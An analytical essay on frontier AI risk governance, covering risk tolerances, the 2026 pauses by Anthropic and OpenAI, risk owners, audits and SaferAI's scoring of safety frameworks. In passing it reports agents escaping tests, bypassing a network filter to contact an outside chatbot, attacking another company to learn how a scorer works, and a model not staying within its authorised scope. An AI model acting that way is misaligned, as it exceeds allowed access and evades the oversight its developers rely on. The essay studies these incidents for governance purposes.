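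A yearly limit is also less meaningful for such a model because the risk can grow from year to year. For example, the yearly risk could start at 0.1% and double every year as criminals build better tools around the model.

| Year | Risk in that year | Total chance of at least one catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 3.1% |

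Suppose the yearly risk from a model is rising and will exceed the developer's limit of 1% in the fifth year. A developer that offers the model only on its own servers can withdraw it before then, but one that has published the weights cannot. A developer should therefore apply its yearly limit to the highest yearly risk it expects over the whole time people might use the model, and set a separate limit on the total risk over that period. The risk may fall instead if defences improve faster than attackers do, but the developer would have to make that case before release.

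One company's decision to publish a model's weights also affects other companies' duties. According to Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy of the EU code, signatories must protect a model against theft until they publish its weights or securely delete them. The duty doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This exemption makes sense for a single model, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. But each more capable model that somebody publishes raises the capability level below which signatories don't have to protect weights, which is another form of risk creep.

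### The pauses of 2026

Avoiding the risk is the most reliable of ISO's options and the most expensive for the developer. Several developers used it in 2026, so we can check whether they were following limits they had set beforehand.

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause now depends on rivals' progress as well as on Anthropic's own safeguards, which it can control and outsiders can ask about.

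Anthropic still paused some work when it saw a reason to. In August 2026, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking evaluations and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's decisions in August came closer to following a rule stated in advance. The company requires safeguards during development for models at the "critical" level of hacking ability. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI could not rule out that level for its next model and had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. A published capability threshold, rather than a stated level of risk, thus seems to have influenced the decision.

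The company's broader pause that month followed the Hugging Face break-in. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning OpenAI uses to prepare models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which it lifted on 28 August. OpenAI's framework had no limit on how often agents could escape from a test, so the company appears to have paused in response to one event.

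OpenAI's September pause was similar. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but outsiders have no way to tell when that condition has been met.

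Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described how OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A risk evaluation should be able to lead a company to withhold a product, as this one did. But OpenAI had not published what rate of such failures it would tolerate, so the decision looks like a judgement about one model and leaves unclear what the model's successor must achieve.

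A good argument for deciding case by case is that developers cannot foresee every risk. Nobody had written a limit for agents that attack another company to learn how a scorer works, so a developer that stopped only at preset limits would have carried on. Unplanned pauses also show that a company will make some sacrifice. But they depend on the judgement of the people in charge at the time, who may decide differently when a rival is about to release something. Campos and colleagues warn that without a well-defined tolerance, risk can keep increasing while safeguards become less adequate.

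A developer can commit to stopping under certain conditions and remain free to stop for any other reason. It might promise to halt a type of run whenever an agent reaches an outside system without permission, and to resume only after 10,000 independent runs in the repaired environment without another escape. That result would support, with 95% confidence, an escape rate below about 0.03%. That limit might be too lax for a powerful model, but people outside the company could debate it before the next incident.

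### Weighing benefits against the remaining risk

One of the deployment criteria in Microsoft's 2025 framework was whether a model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk. The strongest case for including benefits is that withholding a model can also lead to deaths, as can withholding a cancer drug because of its side effects. ISO notes in its vocabulary that taking an opportunity and not taking it are both sources of risk. Even in Guide 51, where the aim is safety, the tolerable level of risk depends partly on what people need the product to do and on cost-effectiveness.

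The strongest argument against allowing more risk when the expected benefits are larger is that the people who benefit and the people who may be harmed are often different, and the developer profits from favouring those who benefit. Benefits are also easy to exaggerate before a release. A limit that rises whenever a product looks valuable enough would constrain a company least on the products it most wants to release.

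Comparing total benefits with total risk can also lead to the wrong choice among ways of releasing the same model. The figures here are invented.

| Release | Lives saved a year | Expected deaths a year | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted hospitals and laboratories | 4,500 | 100 | 4,400 saved |
| Everyone | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 saved |

A release to everyone passes the test, because its benefits are five times its expected harm. But compared with the restricted release, it saves 500 more people and causes 900 more expected deaths. A developer that wants to count benefits should therefore compare each option with the next most cautious one. It should compare only options that meet its risk limit, so that it doesn't use a large benefit to justify an intolerable danger to someone else.

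### Rivals

Anthropic's new condition raises the separate question of whether a developer should accept more risk because a less careful competitor would otherwise take its place. In the strongest version of the argument for doing so, a pause can make the world more dangerous because customers, including criminals, would move to a company with weaker safeguards, and the careful developer would lose influence over the technology's development.

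A pause could increase the total risk from misuse if some of that misuse moved to a rival where it would be more dangerous. If s is the share that would move and r is how many times more dangerous it would be there, the total risk increases only if s × r is greater than 1. For example, if half the misuse moved, it would have to be more than twice as dangerous at the rival for the total risk to increase. A developer that argues against a pause for this reason should publish its estimates of s and r.

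Like the case for marginal risk, this argument is much weaker for accidents during training and testing. Competitors might still use a pause to catch up and run more dangerous experiments of their own, but that effect is less direct and harder to estimate.

The main objection is that every developer can make the same argument at once. If all of them promised to pause only when they had a significant lead over their competitors, at most one would be bound by the promise, and in a close race none would. Each might sincerely believe it was the careful one. A rival's conduct also doesn't make the developer's own model safer. ISO/IEC recommend reviewing the tolerable level of risk, in particular when new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable. Such a review would normally lead to a stricter limit, whereas competition pushes developers to loosen it.

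Going ahead may still be the less dangerous choice in some circumstances. A developer that believes this applies to it should leave its risk limit unchanged and explain why it is exceeding it, as it would with a fixed baseline. Regulators and the public could then see that the company was knowingly taking a risk it had called unacceptable, and they might be able to do something about the competitor it blames.

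## Naming risk owners and checking their decisions

A developer that knowingly exceeds its risk limit needs someone to explain why. If that person also assessed the risk, approved the release and will earn a bonus from it, outsiders have little reason to trust the explanation. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to separate the people who make decisions about a risk from those who advise, oversee and audit them.

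### Where the roles come from

In this scheme, a risk owner is a senior manager responsible for one particular risk. A chief risk officer runs the company's risk management process and challenges the owners, with help from a central team. The officer owns no risks, because owning one would mean checking their own decisions. A committee of the board oversees senior management. Internal auditors may investigate any process in the company and report to a board committee, so that the managers they investigate can't suppress the findings.

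Suppose a model is good at hacking, and the head of products owns the risk that customers will misuse it. She wants to release it to vetted customers, but the chief risk officer objects that nobody has tested the vetting. The head of products still makes the decision, but the board committee hears the objection and can ask for the vetting to be tested before the release. Six months later, internal auditors pick a sample of customers and check whether staff vetted them.

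Under ISO 31000, organisations should identify risk owners. Top management is accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies are accountable for overseeing that work (Ziosi et al., 2025). But the standard doesn't prescribe a chief risk officer or an internal audit function.

Those roles come from corporate governance. Campos and colleagues cite 2017 guidance from COSO, a group of American accounting and finance associations, for naming senior managers as risk owners and escalating decisions quickly when a risk changes. The Institute of Internal Auditors describes similar roles in its Three Lines Model. Managers who run the business are the first line, specialists who advise and challenge them are the second, and internal audit is the third.

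| Role | Main task | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | Manages one risk and answers for it | ISO 31000 and COSO; first line |
| Chief risk officer | Runs the process and challenges owners | Corporate practice, especially in finance; second line |
| Board committee | Oversees senior management | ISO 31000 describes oversight in general; US law requires listed companies to have an audit committee |
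| Internal audit | Checks whether the process works | Third line; the New York Stock Exchange requires it of listed companies |

The American rules exist mainly to protect investors. A board that considered only its company's interests could still approve the release in the earlier example, which benefits a $50 billion company but leaves people as a whole worse off. The roles protect outsiders only if the limit the board enforces accounts for harm to them.

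### A risk register entry

Campos and colleagues also want developers to keep a continuously updated record of every identified risk, called a risk register, that all employees can use. The entry below contains the items they list. It uses the earlier cyber example, in which the tolerance is 1% a year but the developer goes ahead only if the estimated risk is 0.2% or less, to leave a safety margin. The name, dates and budget are invented.

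| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Customers use a model for a cyberattack costing $500 million or more |
| Risk owner | A. Moreau, head of business products, who may suspend any customer's access without asking permission |
| Inherent risk | 39% a year, for a model that scores 80% on the hacking test |
| Residual risk | 0.2% a year, with refusal training, filters, monitoring, account bans and vetting |
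| Key risk indicator (KRI) | Score on the hacking test: 80% |
| Key control indicators (KCIs) | Share of misuse attempts that get past the safeguards: 2%. Estimated attempts by vetted customers: 10 a year |
| Required pairing | Score up to 50%: bypass rate of at most 10%. Up to 80%: at most 2%. Up to 95%: at most 0.4%. Above 95%: no release. Each rule keeps the estimate at or below 0.2%, if attempts stay at 10 a year |
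| Action plan | Cut the bypass rate to 0.4% by 1 June, before the next model is ready (six engineers, $4 million). Outside testers repeat the trials every quarter. If the rate passes 2%, the owner suspends access that day |

The owner's power to suspend access is an addition to Campos and colleagues' proposal, which describes the owner as the person responsible for making sure the company manages the risk. ISO's definition requires authority as well as accountability. An owner who needs the sales department's approval to suspend a customer has little power to prevent an attack, even though they can be blamed for it.

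The entry leaves out theft of the model, a risk the head of security would probably own. If the entry for theft also showed 0.2%, both owners could report meeting the limit, although the combined risk would be about 0.4%, twice what the developer allows. Somebody has to add the entries together, and the chief risk officer is the obvious choice.

Campos and colleagues suggest recording the risk level of the company's riskiest model. This keeps the register short, but it can understate the total risk if criminals misuse several models. A developer with many models on sale should record the combined risk as well.

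### Who can stop a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, gives the main role to a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps oversee the company.

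The board and the trust must approve a risk report in advance only when an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. The procedure doesn't specify who judges whether the role is major. Reports appear every three to six months, not with every release, so the officer's approval is the main check on releases between reports.

Unlike the chief risk officer that Campos and colleagues describe, Anthropic's officer both makes decisions and checks them, because the role includes approving decisions, overseeing the policy's implementation and interpreting its wording. The advantage is that the officer can apparently refuse to approve a release, whereas a chief executive can ignore an adviser. A developer could keep most of this advantage by letting its chief risk officer delay a release but not approve one, and having the board settle disagreements.

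Anthropic has some checks on the officer. If an employee reports the officer for breaking the policy, at least one director must receive the report. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports. Roughly once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. In April, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

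GovAI, an AI governance research centre, observes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic can use the risk reports to signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. The board and the trust would have the most to decide in that situation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts these veto points among the few parts of the policy that matter, but objects that the company can change the policy at any time. The chief executive needs the board's approval for any change, but no outsider can prevent one.

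OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, makes recommendations. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, which the company began to rewrite in 2026, OpenAI's leaders made the final decision and the board could reverse it. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees determinations and that they "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which suggests that staff can sometimes skip the group.

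Google DeepMind and Microsoft publish less about who makes the final decision. When Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks in October 2025, Google relied on its AGI Safety Council and Microsoft on its executive officers.

| Developer | Main role | Final decision on a release | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer and the chief executive | The board and trust, if marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise no stated veto |
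| OpenAI (2025 framework) | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The board |
| Google DeepMind (October 2025) | AGI Safety Council | Unclear to outsiders | Unclear to outsiders |
| Microsoft (October 2025) | Executive officers | The same officers | Unclear to outsiders |

Most companies' frameworks don't make clear who makes final decisions or who can veto them, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A board can usually dismiss the chief executive, so it can ultimately overrule them even if the framework doesn't mention that power. But this helps only if the directors learn about a dangerous release before it happens. A framework should therefore set a deadline for sending the assessment to the board that leaves directors enough time to object.

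### How ownership fails

A risk owner's pay can reward them for accepting more risk than the company allows. Suppose an owner will receive a $2 million bonus if a model launches this year, and would lose $10 million in future pay if the model caused a catastrophe. The owner would benefit financially, on average, from launching at any risk of catastrophe below 20%, even though the company's limit is 1%.

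Delaying a risk owner's bonus by several years gives the owner only a limited incentive to manage the risk. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1%, there is about a 95% chance that none will happen in five years, so an owner who ignored the risk would probably still collect the bonus. The developer could link part of the owner's pay to something it can measure now, such as the bypass rate, provided that someone other than the owner runs the tests.

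Safety measures also have running costs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A manager who pays for this from a product budget has a reason to ask for less monitoring, so paying for it from a central budget would be safer.

Senior managers may not hear about a problem. Campos and colleagues warn that people at each level of a company have reasons to pass on good news and hold back bad news. If each of four levels passed on half of the bad news it received, only about 6% would reach the top. Campos and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting and a culture in which employees can raise problems without fear of retaliation, as in aviation.

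A committee brings together more expertise than one person has and is harder to pressure, but each member may expect somebody else to object. Suppose one person acting alone would have a 50% chance of objecting to a bad release, while each member of a five-person committee would have only a 10% chance. If the members act independently, there is about a 41% chance that at least one of them will object. A committee can reduce this problem by advising one named person, who signs the decision and records any dissent.

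A named owner might have helped before the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test could continue despite an alarm. If OpenAI had made one executive the owner of the risk of agents escaping from tests, and required staff to send that person every such alarm, someone with the power to stop the test would have had to decide whether to accept the advice.

OpenAI's arrangements changed that summer, though people disagree about how. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its central Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI disputed this (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

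Having a leader for each of the three dangers could be the start of a system of risk owners. But the leaders would need the authority to delay a release, which the spokesperson didn't mention. If they became risk owners, the company would also need someone else to challenge them, usually a central team.

Ownership is hardest to assign when several companies share a risk. For example, a developer might test its filters on its own chat product, and a software firm might then connect the model to hospital networks and let it run code. The developer may assume that the firm monitors what the model does there, while the firm assumes that the developer's filters will stop anything dangerous. Each company may have a risk owner, but nobody owns the risk created by connecting the model to the hospital networks.

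ISO's definition of a risk owner doesn't settle who is responsible, because no manager has authority over both companies. The contract could require each company to name a risk owner and list the shared risk in its register, and it could set a deadline for reporting incidents. The developer's risk owner would also need the right to cut off the firm's access. A developer that builds the final product itself doesn't need such a contract, but it still has to divide responsibility among its staff. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to do this for frontier AI in companies with different structures.

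### Evidence from banking

Campos and colleagues present these roles as best practice from other industries, but they give no data on whether the roles reduce harm. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large American bank holding companies on how strong and independent their risk management was. Companies that scored higher before the 2007–2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during the crisis.

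Who the chief risk officer reports to also seems to matter. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that banks did better in the crisis if this officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. More conventional measures of good governance mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results. This supports the separation that Campos and colleagues recommend, and is evidence against assuming that a board is adequate because it looks respectable.

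Neither study shows that the structure caused the better results, since a cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and lend carefully. Both measured losses to the banks rather than harm to the public. An AI developer's risk officer also has almost no record of catastrophes to learn from, while a bank's has thousands of bad loans. The evidence is good enough to justify creating the roles, which cost little compared with training a frontier model, but not to justify lowering a risk estimate because a company has created them.

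### Audits under Illinois law

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring outside audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

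The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. From January 2028 at the earliest, they must hire an auditor every year. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking.

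The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including how the developer designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for them. This assessment should reveal any risk owner who has a title but no authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

The audit tests whether the company complies with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework, but not whether the risk is acceptable. A developer with a lax limit could therefore pass while one with a stricter limit failed for not meeting it. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with financial audits, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

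Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In August, ETV Bharat put OpenAI's annual revenue at about $40 billion, which means the company takes in $3 million about every 40 minutes. OpenAI might worry more about a published report that it had ignored its own risk owners than about the fine.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on highly advanced AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). These are close to the roles Campos and colleagues propose, and companies can adopt them without waiting for 2028.

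However, the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. NDTV Profit reported in *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that dismissed its auditor after a critical report might be embarrassed, but abandoning the accord wouldn't break the law.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, chief executive Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators a place inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026).

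METR, the research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, began its access to Anthropic in October with six employees. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that they have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Tom's Hardware noted in *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* that OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan.

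Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may dispute them publicly without revealing the withheld information. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so these terms appear to be a concession. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

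Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists Anthropic's four requirements for evaluators: expertise, independence, deep access and freedom to publish. METR is fairly independent, since Tom's Hardware reports that it takes no money from AI companies. Faculty, another planned evaluator, has more doubtful independence because it belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, so a harsh review by Faculty could damage Accenture's business.

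Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier developer, and that large banks have whole teams of examiners. Others quoted there welcomed the move. All of them work for companies that sell security services, so they may have a commercial interest in more outside testing.

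Bank examiners differ from METR more in authority than in numbers. They work for a regulator that can give orders to the bank, whereas METR can publish a warning but can't stop a release. Even legal power may not be enough if nobody uses it. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in a review that its supervisors had found weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

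Anthropic could give METR's findings more weight without giving METR a veto. It could promise to delay any release METR objects to until the board has read the objection and the risk owner has answered it in writing.

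## Judging a developer's framework against these requirements

METR's staff can look inside Anthropic, but most people who judge a developer have only its published framework. SaferAI examined twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which Lily Stelling and five co-authors published in December 2025 and later revised.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

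The twelve companies had published frameworks after promising to do so at the AI Seoul Summit. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the same promise but had not published frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues turned the proposal by Campos and colleagues into 65 criteria under four headings: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each heading counts for a quarter of the total, and within each heading the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. One criterion is whether a developer states the most risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for hacking. A developer can meet this criterion by describing a scenario, but a separate criterion requires probability as well as severity.

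A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A bare mention scored 10%, and a structured approach with important gaps scored 50%. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will", because outsiders can't hold a company to something it only says it might do.

One researcher gave the initial scores under three of the headings, and another did so for governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. For each score, the team published its reasoning, quotations from the framework and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees can point to the passage it thinks the team misread.

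### The scores

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
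| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The last row shows what a developer would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. It would reach 54%, three times the median. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. Amazon, for example, names the encryption standards that protect its models, and Naver promises to test a model every three months or whenever its performance increases sixfold. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because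 they face less pressure to carry them out.

Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No company stated a tolerance that combined probability with severity, and none described how it had chosen its tolerance. None scored above 10% for quantifying its safeguards against misuse, such as by setting a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

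Governance has the widest gap between the median and the best provisions. The median score for having an executive risk officer is 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. All twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic's later agreement with METR comes close to such a promise, but it covers only one evaluator.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt governance practices that banks and airlines already use, but that good methods for analysing frontier AI risk may not exist yet. A lack of methods would explain why developers struggle to show that they are within a limit, but not why they haven't stated one, since a company can choose a maximum probability without new science.

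### Near misses

xAI wrote that it wants to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, that cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This is specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a given attack would count. But xAI gave no probability, so a 10% yearly chance of such an attack would be as consistent with its text as a chance of one in a million. It also set no tolerance for loss of control. Stelling and colleagues gave it 50% on the criterion that asks for a tolerance in some form.

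Meta scored 75% on the same criterion by listing the catastrophic outcomes it "must strive to prevent" in each area, including widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. However, a promise to strive sets no limit on risk, so Meta could keep it even as those outcomes became more likely.

NVIDIA comes closer to a formula, defining risk as likelihood times severity times observability, but it doesn't seem to apply this to particular risk scenarios. Even if it did, it would still have to decide which of the resulting scores are too high.

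Google DeepMind scored only 10%, partly because it stated that it has no explicit risk acceptance criteria for misalignment. It explained that its thresholds for this danger are exploratory. Readers can at least see this gap, which they could not if the company had only promised to keep risk "acceptable".

xAI also set two limits on test results, which the Future of Life Institute describes in its own review of the frameworks. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The first limit amounts to a refusal rate above 95%, which looks much like the kind of number that Stelling and colleagues say no company has specified. They may have counted it as a measure of the model's risk instead of its safeguards.

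In either case, the number doesn't measure how much risk xAI accepts, because xAI linked it to no threat scenario. In the earlier cyber example, if 5% of misuse attempts got past the safeguards, the yearly risk would be about 0.05% for the model that scored 20% on the hacking test and about 2.5% for the model that scored 80%.

### Versions that have changed

A score applies to one version of a framework. Two companies replaced their frameworks while SaferAI was working on its assessment, Anthropic replaced its framework afterwards, and OpenAI added a second document.

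| Developer | Version SaferAI scored | What changed | Does the newer text give a maximum probability of catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | August 2025 | Replaced a version from February 2025 | No |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 | Replaced version 2.0 | No |
| Anthropic | 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0 in February 2026, then 3.4 in July | Not in its thresholds or recommendations |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Added a second framework in May 2026 and began rewriting the first in August | No, in the second framework |

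xAI's February version promised that outside teams would test its safeguards. In August, the company wrote only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold with the example of AI research going twice as fast as in 2020–2024, but replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also removed the names of the councils that review decisions. The AGI Safety Council that Ziosi and colleagues found in October 2025 was in version 2.0, which was already out of date.

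Stelling and colleagues lowered the scores for these changes. They acknowledge that a company may simplify its public text while improving its internal practice, but neither company published its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether that happened here.

Anthropic explained why it rewrote its policy. The earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because rivals might not do the same. A personal post on the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals made no similar ones.

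Some of the new thresholds are more precise than the tolerance. Anthropic would consider AI research automated if, for example, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. But it recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that people won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. This resembles a limit on added risk, but nobody can calculate whether a company has exceeded it. Anthropic also says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without the figures in California's law. The 34% that put Anthropic first therefore belongs to a policy it no longer follows.

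### How far to trust the scores

The study measures what companies wrote, which can differ from what they did. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its model Grok 4 without the document that normally contains them. OpenAI's framework ranked second, yet OpenAI ran the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. A company may also do more than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues reply that developers should make the practices they looked for public. That is reasonable for something as basic as a risk limit but less so for security details.

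The criteria also reward a commitment without checking whether it is a good one, so a developer could score well for stating a tolerance of a 20% yearly chance of a million deaths. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ask whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. They would have graders look for a clear causal path from the company's measures to a low level of risk, evidence that each step works, and agreement among experts. They propose seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but concede that many are hard to measure objectively. Their grades would come closer than SaferAI's scores to measuring safety, but would be harder for an outsider to check.

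SaferAI also chose the standard. Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray wrote both the proposal and the study, so a score of 18% means that a company is far from what they recommend. Other experts might recommend something else. Koessler and colleagues, for instance, would have companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds. The kind of absolute prohibition that Raman and colleagues favour would score low on a criterion that requires a probability. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and note that many of its practices had broad support in an earlier expert survey.

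A more direct conflict of interest concerns G42, an Abu Dhabi company. SaferAI contributed to writing G42's framework, then ranked it third, with 90% on several criteria. SaferAI discloses this in footnotes. Without G42, the median would still be 18% and Anthropic and OpenAI would still come first, so the main findings don't depend on it. The 54% figure would fall somewhat, since only G42 has the kind of management risk committee that SaferAI looks for.

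Small differences between companies mean little. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, and if all 65 criteria had the same weight, raising three scores from 25% to 50% would add more than a point. The lead also depends on governance, because OpenAI is ahead by about 33% to 29% when only the other three headings are averaged. The gap between these two companies and Cohere is much too large to come from such choices about scoring and weighting.

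### Two other assessments

Ziosi and colleagues gave no scores when they compared five frameworks with ISO-style standards. They credit developers with several things that general risk management standards lack or rarely include:

- channels that staff can use to report serious incidents
- early tests that trigger a deeper examination
- testing by outside evaluators
- tests that give a model extra tools, to show what customers might build with it.

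The standards are credited with requiring organizations to justify their risk criteria, assess risk before and after safeguards, and provide enough staff and money to do the work. Most developers' frameworks are vague about these resources or don't mention them.

Developers could also copy a rule from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. It lets a company reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences could create hazards. Meta and Anthropic compare new models with earlier ones when deciding how much testing to do, but Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear whether the companies examine the differences in this way. A new model that looks like a small improvement on an old one could therefore get too little testing.

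The Oxford-led comparison is a good reason to check whether a developer invites outsiders to attack its safeguards and whether it justifies its limits. A reader who used ISO 31000 alone would give no particular credit for the outside attacks, and one who only compared developers with each other might not notice that none of them justifies its limits. Three authors of the Oxford-led comparison work at SaferAI, so its agreement with SaferAI's study is not independent confirmation.

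The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, rates companies more broadly. According to Stelling and colleagues, its AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators in six areas, including some unrelated to frameworks. Its indicator on risk tolerance describes the text of each framework under headings taken from SaferAI. The institute also looked for frameworks from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and found none. SaferAI scored only companies that had published one, which makes the industry look better than it is. If the six companies that broke their promise to publish counted as zero, the median score would fall from 18% to about 13.5%.

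SaferAI rates Meta above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. The index puts Google DeepMind ahead, as does AI Lab Watch, another independent scorecard, by 20% to 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that the other two count things such as safety research and published descriptions of models, while SaferAI counts only commitments in the framework. Meta had written more explicitly about how its models might cause harm and how it would monitor them after release. The broader ratings probably deserve more weight in judging which company takes safety more seriously, but SaferAI's are more useful for deciding what a company can be held to.

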